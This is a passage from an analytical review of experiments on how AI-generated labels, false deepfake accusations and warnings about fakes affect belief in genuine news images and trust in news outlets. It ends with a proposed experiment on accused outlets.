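The experiment by Höltervennhoff and colleagues tested this error, but the result is inconclusive. People believed about 37% of the true claims with human-made images when all labels were correct and about 35% when two of the six images were mislabelled, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.18).

This result is not evidence that wrong labels are harmless. Each participant in the third group saw only two true claims with a wrongly labelled image, and the researchers averaged belief in these with belief in four unlabelled true claims. If the wrong labels caused the whole two-point drop, belief in the mislabelled posts fell by about five points. The margin of error runs from a rise of about three points to a fall of about 13, so there could have been no effect, or a larger fall than labels caused anywhere else in the experiment.

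The choice of photographs may also have made the damage look smaller. Even without labels, participants disbelieved nearly two-thirds of the true claims with human-made images, so their belief had less room to fall than it would have had with, for example, a routine news photograph from a familiar newspaper.

Still, the experiment had as few synthetic images with missing labels as wrongly labelled photographs, and the missing labels clearly affected belief. So in this set of posts, missing labels probably changed belief more than wrong labels did. A test with more wrongly labelled photographs of ordinary news events would show whether this difference is general.

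### False labels on genuine headlines

Altay and Gilardi had more data on wrong labels. One group in their first experiment saw an AI label on four of the eight human-written headlines. Participants rated these headlines lower than unlabelled human-written ones, and the difference was statistically significant in each of three comparisons:

- 0.12 points lower than the unlabelled headlines that the same group saw
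- 0.18 points lower than in the group that saw no labels
- 0.20 points lower than in the group whose labels were all correct

Correct labels on all the ChatGPT headlines lowered their ratings by 0.17 points, almost the same amount. Readers rated labelled headlines lower whether or not the label was true. A "FALSE" label on false headlines lowered ratings by 0.56 points, so readers did not take "AI-generated" to mean "false".

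A second experiment, with 3,003 people in the United States and Britain, examined why AI labels made readers sceptical. The label had no measurable effect when participants were told that "AI-generated" meant a journalist had written the article and AI had only improved its clarity and style. When the explanation was that AI had chosen the topic and written the whole article, the label lowered ratings about as much as it did with no explanation. Altay and Gilardi conclude that people who see an unexplained AI label assume that AI did all the work.

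If people read labels on photographs the same way, a notice that AI had blurred some family pictures might have done little harm to Ro Khanna's credibility. But the experiment tested text, and viewers may be less forgiving of AI edits to a photograph, because even a small edit can change what the photograph proves.

### A genuine speech called a deepfake

A false accusation that gave reasons had the largest effects. In *It's Nothing but a Deepfake!*, Hameleers and Marquart (2023) showed 788 Dutch adults an authentic video in which the EU politician Frans Timmermans spoke about climate policy. Some participants then read a fabricated fact-check that said the makers had used AI "to make Timmermans say things he never said" and blamed the climate lobby. Others read one that said the video contained inaccurate claims. A control group read nothing further.

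Both accusations made the video less credible. The main results appear as a chart, but an earlier trial with 108 people indicates the size of the effect. On a scale from 1 to 7, the video's average credibility was 4.37 without an accusation, 3.84 after the accusation of inaccuracy and 3.78 after the deepfake accusation. Participants in the main experiment found the deepfake accusation less credible than the milder one, but it reduced the video's credibility just as much. An accusation can evidently raise doubts about a video even when people don't find the accusation very convincing.

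Three days later, people who had read either accusation still rated the video lower than the control group did. People who first read the accusation after three days also rated the video lower than they had before. False accusations about the photographs from Iran often went unanswered for one to four days, so an effect that lasts three days could cover most of the period in which people first learn about an event. Hameleers and Marquart did not test whether a reply would have restored belief in the video.

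Neither accusation changed support for the climate policies in the speech. This is only partly reassuring for photojournalism, because viewers presumably had other reasons for their opinions on climate policy, while a news photograph may be someone's only reason for believing that an event happened.

People who thought climate change was urgent lost more confidence in the video than those who did not, but only in the first round of questions. The researchers had expected them to lose less. They suggest that people who already distrusted the message had little belief left to lose.

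The size of the effect is uncertain for two reasons. First, three groups had seen the same video and no accusation when they first rated it, yet two of them gave significantly different ratings. The researchers do not explain this difference, and some of the other differences may have the same unknown cause. Second, the control group read no second article, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of an AI accusation from that of reading any critical article.

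Hameleers and Marquart describe an experiment by Freeze and colleagues in which misinformation warnings made news articles less credible, whether or not the warnings were justified. A politician's denial may have a different effect, since viewers can see the motive for it. Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026) describe earlier evidence on the liar's dividend for audio and video as inconclusive.

### What false labels do to the way people see a face

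A label might change how people process a picture, not just what they say about it. If so, a false label would be harder to correct, because people might not realise that it had influenced them. Mitrevska and colleagues describe an experiment by Eiserbeck and colleagues, who showed people real photographs of faces and said that some were AI-generated. When people believed that a smiling face was AI-generated, much of the brain's usual emotional response to it disappeared, but there was no such change for angry faces.

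Mitrevska and colleagues showed participants real and synthetic faces that were labelled "Made with AI", labelled "Made by a human" or left unlabelled. Participants looked at more points on a labelled face but spent less time on each.

Wrongly labelled faces probably produced a stronger re-evaluation signal than unlabelled faces. The estimated difference was 0.17 microvolts, with a 95% interval from −0.02 to 0.36. This estimate combines real faces labelled as AI with synthetic faces labelled as human, so it cannot show which error caused the difference.

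The researchers' choice of faces also weakens their conclusion that viewers have little basis for rejecting a wrong label. They selected synthetic faces that an earlier group of 169 people had recognised as AI-generated, so viewers might have known that some labels were wrong. The study did not measure trust, so it adds little to the evidence on how much a false label damages credibility.

### Effects beyond perceived accuracy

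A label can lower belief in a post without changing what people say they would do with it. In both rounds of the experiment by Wittenberg and colleagues, the "AI-Generated" label had no significant effect on whether people said they would share, like or comment on a post. People share posts for being funny or relevant as well as for being true. An unlabelled fake may therefore spread no further than a labelled one, although more of the people who see it will believe it.

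*AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2025) reports similarly limited effects in a random sample of 3,861 British adults. Participants read an article about universal basic income that looked like a BBC News page and included an image. For some, the article ended with a notice that ChatGPT had generated it. The notice lowered the article's perceived accuracy by 0.163 points on a five-point scale and slightly reduced interest in the policy. It did not change support for the policy or general concern about online misinformation.

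This sample represents the British public better than volunteers from paid survey sites do. But the notice covered the text and the image together, so the result does not show how readers would respond to a label on the photograph alone. The effect was much smaller among people who had first read a short explanation of generative AI. The penalty may therefore shrink as people become used to the technology.

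Political messages can remain persuasive after readers learn that AI wrote them. Hedrih (2026), in *Slapping an "AI-generated" label on political messages*, reports an experiment in which more than 1,500 Americans read messages about public policies. The messages changed opinions by almost 10 percentage points on average, whether the label named AI or a human expert as the writer. This result is weak evidence that a false AI label would do no harm to a photojournalist, because a news photograph is useful as evidence only if the scene was real, whereas an argument can be sound whoever wrote it.

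### Comparing the effects of the two errors

The table lists the experiments that tested a wrong or missing label, or compared items with and without a label. The figures are on different scales, so a larger number does not always mean a larger effect.

| Study | Item | Outcome | Effect of the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| **False positives** | | | |
| Höltervennhoff and colleagues | Human-made images, two of six wrongly labelled | Belief in true claims | About 2 points lower across all six posts, not significant |
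| Altay and Gilardi | Human-written headlines | Accuracy and sharing, 6-point scale | 0.12 to 0.20 points lower |
| Hameleers and Marquart | Authentic video called a deepfake | Credibility, 7-point scale | 0.59 points lower in the trial; still lower after three days in the main experiment |
| **False negatives** | | | |
| Höltervennhoff and colleagues | Synthetic images, two of six unlabelled | Belief in false claims | About 4 points higher across all six posts |
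| Altay and Gilardi | ChatGPT headlines, half unlabelled | Accuracy and sharing, 6-point scale | 0.14 points higher than labelled ones |
| Wittenberg and colleagues | Misleading synthetic images | Belief in the claim | 0.14 standard deviations higher than with a label |

The two errors can be compared most fairly within one experiment, where the participants, labels and questions are the same. For headlines, Altay and Gilardi found that a wrong label lowered belief in a human-written headline about as much as a missing label raised belief in one written by ChatGPT. For images, Höltervennhoff and colleagues found a clearer effect from missing labels, but their estimate for wrong labels is too imprecise to rule out an equally large effect.

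The drop for the video in the Timmermans trial was about 10% of the scale, compared with 2% to 4% for mislabelled headlines, but the strength of the accusation may explain the gap better than the medium does. Participants in that trial read a whole article accusing the video's makers of deception, while the headlines carried only a short label. The "FALSE" label lowered headline ratings by about 11% of the scale, so the table does not establish that false positives do more damage to video than to headlines. The article, a fabricated fact-check, is also a better model for the accusations against The New York Times than for a label on Instagram.

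Equal changes in belief can also have different consequences. None of these experiments measured how much it matters to the people affected when someone doubts a true report or believes a hoax.

### Labels that vouch for authentic photographs

The main proposed remedy is to label authentic images as well as synthetic ones. Höltervennhoff and colleagues recommend exploring this partly because their participants doubted true claims too readily. They cite Pfänder and Altay's review of 67 papers, which found that people are more prone to doubt true news than to believe false news. YouTube already adds the words "Captured with a camera" to a video's description when C2PA metadata confirms that the video was.

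If viewers understood and trusted such a label, it would counter accusations that AI had made the photograph. But it could also make people warier of authentic photographs without one, as the "TRUE" stamps did with unstamped headlines.

Viewers may also misunderstand what the label certifies. Höltervennhoff and colleagues describe an experiment by Feng and colleagues with provenance indicators similar to C2PA's, in which participants confused the credibility of the indicator with that of the media. Wittenberg and colleagues warn that people may use provenance information to judge whether a message is true, even when it provides little evidence either way.

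The label "Captured with a camera" would be accurate on the Hyde Park post, because the photograph of the rubbish was real, but the caption blamed the wrong people. AI labels on other posts had already made false claims with real photographs slightly more believable, and a label confirming that the photograph is real could make them more believable still.

The newer evidence from faces does not settle how large this risk is. Mitrevska and colleagues put the label "Made by a human" on some synthetic faces as well as on real ones, and they see a case for labelling human-made images alongside AI ones. But they measured attention and brain activity, not whether the label made people trust an authentic picture or believe a false caption.

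A useful test would show people authentic photographs with true and false captions, each with and without a camera label, and include some authentic photographs that nobody had signed. It could also compare "Captured with a camera" with a longer label that also says nobody has checked the caption. Altay and Gilardi found that a clear explanation could remove the penalty from an AI label, so one might also stop people from trusting a camera label too much.

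## Experiments on trust in news outlets and in genuine news

Readers may use a label on one picture to judge whoever published it. Their trust in the photograph, the story and the newspaper can change separately, and researchers cannot distinguish these reactions by measuring only belief in a post.

### When an AI label lowers trust in the outlet

Toff and Simon, in *Or they could just not use it?*, measured trust in the outlet and belief in the article separately. They showed 1,483 Americans one of three AI-written news articles, about the film *Barbie*, a summit of the BRICS countries or the criminal investigation of Hunter Biden. The byline named a made-up outlet, Intelligent Press. Some participants also saw a label saying the outlet had used AI to generate the article, and some saw a list of the sources behind it.

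On a scale from 0 to 10, participants rated the outlet's trustworthiness at 5.9 on average without the AI label and 5.5 with it. They rated the article's accuracy and fairness almost the same either way, so they apparently trusted the outlet less because it used AI, not because they found fault with the article.

The loss of trust was largest among people who generally trusted the news and people who knew most about how journalists work. People who did not trust the news at all rated the outlet about the same with or without the label. The list of sources removed most of the loss.

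If a wrong label on a real photograph works the same way, it will somewhat reduce trust in the outlet even among readers who still believe that the event happened, who are also likely to be the readers the outlet depends on. Evidence that the scene was real, such as a match with a satellite image, might not fully restore that trust, because the outlet would also have to show that it had not used AI. Naming the photographer and publishing the frames taken just before and after the photograph could help in the way the list of sources did, but Toff and Simon tested only articles.

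The 0.4-point drop is at best a rough guide to how a wrong label would affect trust in a real newspaper. Intelligent Press disclosed its use of AI, whereas a wrong label on a newspaper's photograph suggests that the newspaper hid it, which readers may judge more harshly. But participants had never heard of Intelligent Press, so the label was a large part of what they knew about it, while readers of a familiar newspaper can weigh one label against years of experience. Research with real outlets is under way. Trusting News' *How AI disclosures in news help — and also hurt — trust with audiences* describes tests with ten newsrooms in the United States, Brazil and Switzerland.

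The amount of detail in a disclosure may matter too. In *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?*, Prajod (2026) showed 40 people news stories with no AI disclosure, a one-line disclosure or a detailed one. Only the detailed disclosure lowered trust and subscriptions, though both kinds led people to check sources more often. With so few participants, the study could easily have missed a small loss of trust from the one-line disclosure, the kind most like a platform's label.

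### The Süddeutsche Zeitung experiment

Learning how convincing AI images are might also be enough to make people lose trust in an outlet that nobody has accused of anything. Campante, Durante and colleagues (2026) tested this in *GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption* with readers of Süddeutsche Zeitung, a respected German daily with about 285,000 online subscribers. One of the researchers works for the newspaper.

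In February and March 2025, the newspaper invited subscribers by email and 1% of its website visitors through a pop-up window to take a short picture quiz. Of the 17,199 people who took it, 94% were subscribers. The researchers randomly assigned about half of them to see three pairs of pictures, each with one real photograph and one AI-generated image, and asked them which one was AI-generated. The other half saw only real photographs, including the originals of the AI images, and had to say which countries the photographs came from.

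Participants got 28% of the answers right in the AI quiz, barely more than the 25% expected from guessing at random among "left", "right", "both" and "none". Only about 2% got all three questions right. In the quiz about countries, participants got 88% of the answers right.

| Outcome | Effect of the AI quiz |
|---|---|
| Concern about misinformation | 0.31 standard deviations higher |
| Trust in Süddeutsche Zeitung | About 0.06 standard deviations lower |
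| Amount readers said they would pay for news | No measurable change |
| Daily visits to the newspaper's pages, first three days | 2.5% higher |
| Subscribers remaining after five months | 1.2 percentage points more |

The quiz slightly lowered trust in every outlet and platform the researchers asked about: Süddeutsche Zeitung, the public broadcasters ARD and ZDF, the tabloid Bild, X, Instagram and TikTok. An earlier version of the study, by Campante and colleagues in 2025, reports that trust in news fell by 0.1 standard deviations. That matches the effect on the average of all six ratings, while the effect on each rating alone was about half as large. Trust in Süddeutsche Zeitung fell from about 2.91 to 2.89 on a scale with a maximum of 3. The sample was large enough to detect a change too small for an editor to notice.

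The newspaper could link about 6,000 participants to records of their activity on its website. In the first three days, the AI quiz produced roughly one extra visit a day for every nine readers. The effect then shrank, and from the sixth day it was too small to distinguish from chance. The extra reading seems to have been mainly political and economic news, with no increase for sport. Heavy readers visited more often, while light readers did not change their habits.

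The effect on subscriptions lasted longer. After five months, about 2.9% of subscribers who had taken the AI quiz had cancelled, compared with about 4.1% of those who had taken the other quiz. Campante and colleagues describe this as a drop of about a third and estimate that it would be worth €456,000 a year to the newspaper. The difference in their sample was only about 37 subscribers, so the true effect could be considerably smaller or larger.

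It is also unclear how three questions could change cancellations months later, since their effect on visits faded within about a week. A follow-up survey in February 2026, with a different sample of 1,683 people, found no remaining effect on concern about misinformation or trust in any of the outlets. Perhaps a few days of heavier use helped some readers decide the subscription was worth keeping, but the researchers have not shown this.

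*Information Interventions about Deepfakes and their Impact on News Consumption* (2025) registers a larger experiment with about 150,000 of the newspaper's subscribers. A third were emailed an article and quiz about spotting deepfake videos, a third were emailed a link to an ordinary article, and a third received no email. Campante's plan for the first experiment, registered in advance as *AI Misinformation and Trust in News* (2025), left open whether trust would rise or fall. The plan for the larger one predicts more engagement with a trusted outlet, so a positive result would be more convincing. The entry, last updated in October 2025, gives no results.

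### Why readers may trust a newspaper less but use it more

Campante and colleagues suggest that readers compare sources. In their model, each source gives a noisy signal of the truth, and readers prefer sources with less noise. AI fakes add noise to every source, but a careful outlet lets in only a fraction of it because it checks its pictures. The outlet may therefore become less reliable than it used to be while gaining an advantage over its rivals.

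For example, suppose a reader relies on a newspaper with a variance of 1 and a social media feed with a variance of 2. The most accurate way to combine them is to weight each source by one divided by its variance, which gives the newspaper two-thirds of the weight. Now suppose AI fakes add 2 to the variance of the feed. The newspaper's new weight depends on how much of that noise it lets in:

| | Newspaper's variance | Feed's variance | Weight on the newspaper |
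|---|---|---|---|
| **Before AI fakes** | 1 | 2 | 67% |
| **Newspaper lets in 25%** | 1.5 | 4 | 73% |
| **Newspaper lets in 50%** | 2 | 4 | 67% |
| **Newspaper lets in 100%** | 3 | 4 | 57% |

With these invented numbers, the newspaper gains readers' attention only if it keeps out more than half of the added noise. Its own reports become less reliable in every case, so readers can trust it less and still use it more.

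Labelling errors could reverse the gain. An outlet looks less careful when it is found to have published an AI image without a label or to have labelled a real photograph as AI. Readers who had placed it in the second row of the table could then move it to the third or fourth.

The quiz did neither of these things to Süddeutsche Zeitung. It contained no bad news about the newspaper, and offering it may even have shown that the editors took fakes seriously. The experiment therefore provides evidence about growing public awareness of AI images, but very little about an outlet that someone has caught or accused. Nearly all the participants were also paying subscribers whose trust in the newspaper was already near the top of the scale. An unfamiliar local news site might lose trust from the same quiz and gain no visits.

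### Warnings that spread doubt to genuine recordings

Knowing that fakes exist can also make people doubt genuine recordings. In *The Negative Consequences of Informing Voters about Deepfakes*, Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow (2022) hired an actor to play a politician who promised to make doctors try essential oils on cancer patients before conventional treatment. They also made a deepfake of the same speech. Each of 1,396 Americans watched one version, and half saw a warning above it that computers can now make people appear to say things they never said.

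Participants could not tell the real video from the deepfake, with or without the warning. Among those who watched the deepfake, the warning raised the share who thought it was fake from 24% to 35% and lowered the share who disagreed from 44% to 26%. The warning also made people more likely to call the real video fake.

In a second experiment, Ternovski and colleagues showed 1,925 people a genuine clip from a 2002 debate in which the Republican Mitt Romney promised to protect a woman's right to choose an abortion. All of them knew that Romney was a Republican, so the promise was likely to surprise them. The same warning made them more likely to think the clip was a deepfake, and it changed which policies they associated with Romney.

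The warning appeared directly above the video, so viewers could reasonably take it as a hint about that video. This made it more like an AI flag than a newspaper article about deepfakes in general. The researchers had also chosen statements that viewers might find hard to believe. A general warning read a week earlier would probably do less to lower trust in an unsurprising news photograph.

Seeing a deepfake can leave people unsure even when it does not fool them. *Deepfakes and Disinformation* (Vaccari and Chadwick, 2020) reports an experiment on 2,005 British participants that used a well-known video in which the comedian Jordan Peele speaks through a synthetic Barack Obama and insults Donald Trump. Some participants saw the whole video, which reveals the trick, while others saw a clip that ended before the reveal. Those who saw the shorter clips were no more likely to believe that Obama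 had insulted Trump, but more of them said they did not know whether he had.

Participants who were unsure also trusted news on social media less. Chadwick and Vaccari interpret this as an effect of the uncertainty, which is plausible, but they could not assign uncertainty at random. People who already distrusted social media may have been more inclined to answer "don't know". The study also lacked a group that watched no video, and its questions did not cover any particular news outlet.

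### Healthy scepticism and indiscriminate distrust

A warning produces healthy scepticism if it makes people better at telling genuine content from false content (their sensitivity, or d'). If it leads them to reject more of both, it has only made them more distrustful.

Accurate education about AI can fail to help people tell true news from false. In *Echoes of Doubt*, Tulin, Pantazi and colleagues showed people videos explaining how ChatGPT and the image generator Midjourney can produce political disinformation or art. Afterwards participants called more online news false but were no better at telling true news from false. Participants also had a slight general tendency to judge online news false.

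That tendency is common. *Spotting false news and doubting true news* (Pfänder and Altay, 2025) combined the results of 67 papers in which 194,438 people from 40 countries judged the accuracy of news. People rated true news as much more accurate than false news, by 1.12 standard deviations. But they were somewhat better at recognising false news as false than true news as true, by 0.32 standard deviations.

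On a scale from 0 to 1, the average rating was 0.60 for true news and 0.36 for false news. A perfect judge would rate all true news at 1 and all false news at 0, so people were off by 0.40 for true news and 0.36 for false news. Pfänder and Altay call the gap between these errors a scepticism bias. This bias was about twice as large in studies that showed headlines with pictures as in studies that showed only text. The studies also differed in other ways, so the pictures may not be the cause, but the comparison does not support the idea that a picture automatically makes people believe a story.

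The bias makes false positives more worrying because a wrong AI label confirms a doubt that many viewers already have, so they may have little reason to question the label or look for a correction. But viewers who already doubt an image also have less belief in it to lose. The meta-analysis included no tests of labels that could show which effect is stronger.

Pfänder and Altay also point out that people encounter far more true news than false news. Suppose a reader sees 95 true stories and 5 false ones, and a warning makes them reject an extra 5% of each kind. They will reject 19 more true stories for every additional false one. A warning that looks fair in an experiment with equal numbers of true and false stories can therefore do harm in ordinary life, as AI flags can.

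The scepticism bias may partly reflect which stories researchers choose. Most of the studies took their false news from fact-checking sites, and such stories may be unusually easy to doubt. Three papers instead used fresh headlines collected automatically from news outlets. Their participants, all American, were worse at telling true from false and tended to believe too much. Readers who see a photograph within an hour of an event may be more like those participants than like people judging a hoax from a fact-checking site.

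In the Süddeutsche Zeitung experiment, readers' stated trust fell by similar amounts for their own newspaper and for TikTok, but they then visited the newspaper more often. This is a sensible response to learning that pictures elsewhere may be fake. Prajod's participants also checked sources more often after a one-line disclosure, without a measurable loss of trust. Surveys that measure only trust would miss both changes in behaviour and make healthy scepticism look like damage.

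### Tests of the liar's dividend

In *The Liar's Dividend*, Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024) tested whether politicians gain by calling a true story fake. They ran five experiments with more than 15,000 American adults in 2021 and 2022. Participants learned about a real scandal in which one of four politicians, two from each party, had said something offensive or embarrassing. They read about it or, in two experiments, watched it on video. Some then read an invented reply in which the politician falsely called the story or video fake.

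One kind of reply suggested that people can no longer know what is true, and the other blamed political opponents. The table compares support for politicians who gave these replies with support for politicians who said nothing.

| Politician's reply | Scandal in text | Scandal on video |
|---|---|---|
| **Appeal to uncertainty** | 0.17 standard deviations higher | No significant effect |
| **Blame for opponents** | 0.21 standard deviations higher | No significant effect in 2021; 0.14 standard deviations higher in 2022 |

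In the first experiment, 44% of people who read about a scandal and saw no reply said they would not support the politician. Among those who saw a short false reply of either kind, the share was between 32% and 34%.

The replies also worked on people outside the politician's party. Blaming opponents raised support by 0.28 standard deviations among people from the politician's party and by 0.17 among people from the other party. Giving loyal voters permission to disbelieve is therefore at most part of how denials work.

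The replies also did not work only by changing what people believed. Most of the experiments found no clear effect on belief in the scandal, perhaps because the question was ambiguous. When Schiff and colleagues asked more directly whether the politician had really made the remark, 44% of people who saw no reply thought so, compared with 36% of those who saw the appeal to uncertainty and 35% of those who saw the attack on opponents. Some people may have given the politician more support while still believing the story.

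The politicians' false denials were much less effective against video than against text, but the medium may not be the only reason. To dismiss a video, the politician had to claim that someone had made a deepfake, whereas to dismiss a text they only had to say that the story was untrue. Participants may have found the deepfake claim harder to accept. The share of participants who had never heard of deepfakes also fell from 22% in the first video experiment to 8% in the second, where blaming opponents worked. The second experiment also took place just after an election, when party loyalties may have been stronger.

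Since then, image and video generators have improved greatly, and in March 2026 many people dismissed the genuine café video of Netanyahu. The weak results for video are therefore only limited reassurance. None of the experiments used a still photograph. A photograph usually gives viewers fewer details to check than a video does, but unlike a written report it shows the event. Politicians might therefore benefit more from falsely calling a photograph fake than a video, but less than from falsely denying a written report, though only an experiment could show this.

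The link with AI may also be weaker than the term "liar's dividend" suggests. In a further experiment, an appeal to uncertainty earned politicians slightly more support than an apology did, but not significantly more than a plain denial that didn't mention misinformation. Politicians have always been able to deny things, and the existence of fakes may have made denial only slightly more useful.

The false claims had no measurable effect on trust in the media compared with silence. Trust was 0.12 standard deviations lower after a false claim than after an apology, but Schiff and colleagues think the apology may have raised trust by confirming that reporters had been right. Only a quarter to a third of participants trusted the media to begin with. The researchers removed the names of the news organisations, so participants could not lose trust in the specific outlet that broke the story. A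 photographer or newspaper that a politician accuses by name of fakery might lose more trust.

### An experiment on accused outlets

None of these experiments told people that a real outlet's authentic photograph was AI-generated, or that the outlet had published a synthetic one, and then measured their trust in that outlet. The British experiment by Adena and colleagues comes closest, because it linked suspicion of a photograph to lower ratings of the outlet. But people who already thought poorly of an outlet may have been more likely to suspect its pictures.

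To separate cause from effect, researchers would need to decide at random who hears the accusation. They could show everyone the same article from a familiar newspaper and divide people into five groups:

| Group | Picture in the article | What participants learn next |
|---|---|---|
| **Comparison** | Authentic | Nothing |
| **False accusation** | Authentic | A platform label calls it AI-generated |
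| **Answered accusation** | Authentic | The same label, then the newspaper's proof |
| **Exposed fake** | Synthetic | Another news organisation exposes it |
| **Corrected fake** | Synthetic | The newspaper finds and corrects the mistake |

Participants would then rate the picture, the newspaper, rival newspapers and AI labels in general, on the same day and again a few weeks later. The ratings of rivals would show whether distrust spreads to outlets that had done nothing wrong. The design would also test the earlier model of trust, which predicts a much larger loss of trust from an exposed fake than from an accusation readers cannot check, and almost none from an accusation the newspaper has disproved.

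The experiment would need about 540 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop of 0.4 points, the size that Toff and Simon found. Detecting a drop as small as the one in trust in Süddeutsche Zeitung would require more than 4,000 people in each group. If a small study found no damage, that would therefore be weak evidence that there was none.

Researchers would also have to deceive participants about a real newspaper and tell them the truth afterwards. Schiff and colleagues faced a similar problem and chose politicians who had left office, so that the invented replies would not affect an election. A made-up newspaper would avoid the risk, but participants would have no existing trust in it to lose.

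Publishers could learn how readers respond to real mistakes without deceiving anyone. Süddeutsche Zeitung, one of the German outlets that ran SalamPix pictures, can link subscribers to their visits and cancellations. It could compare subscribers who read its correction with similar subscribers who did not. But people who read corrections may be unusually loyal or critical, so the newspaper would learn more if it had chosen at random which readers received the correction by email first.
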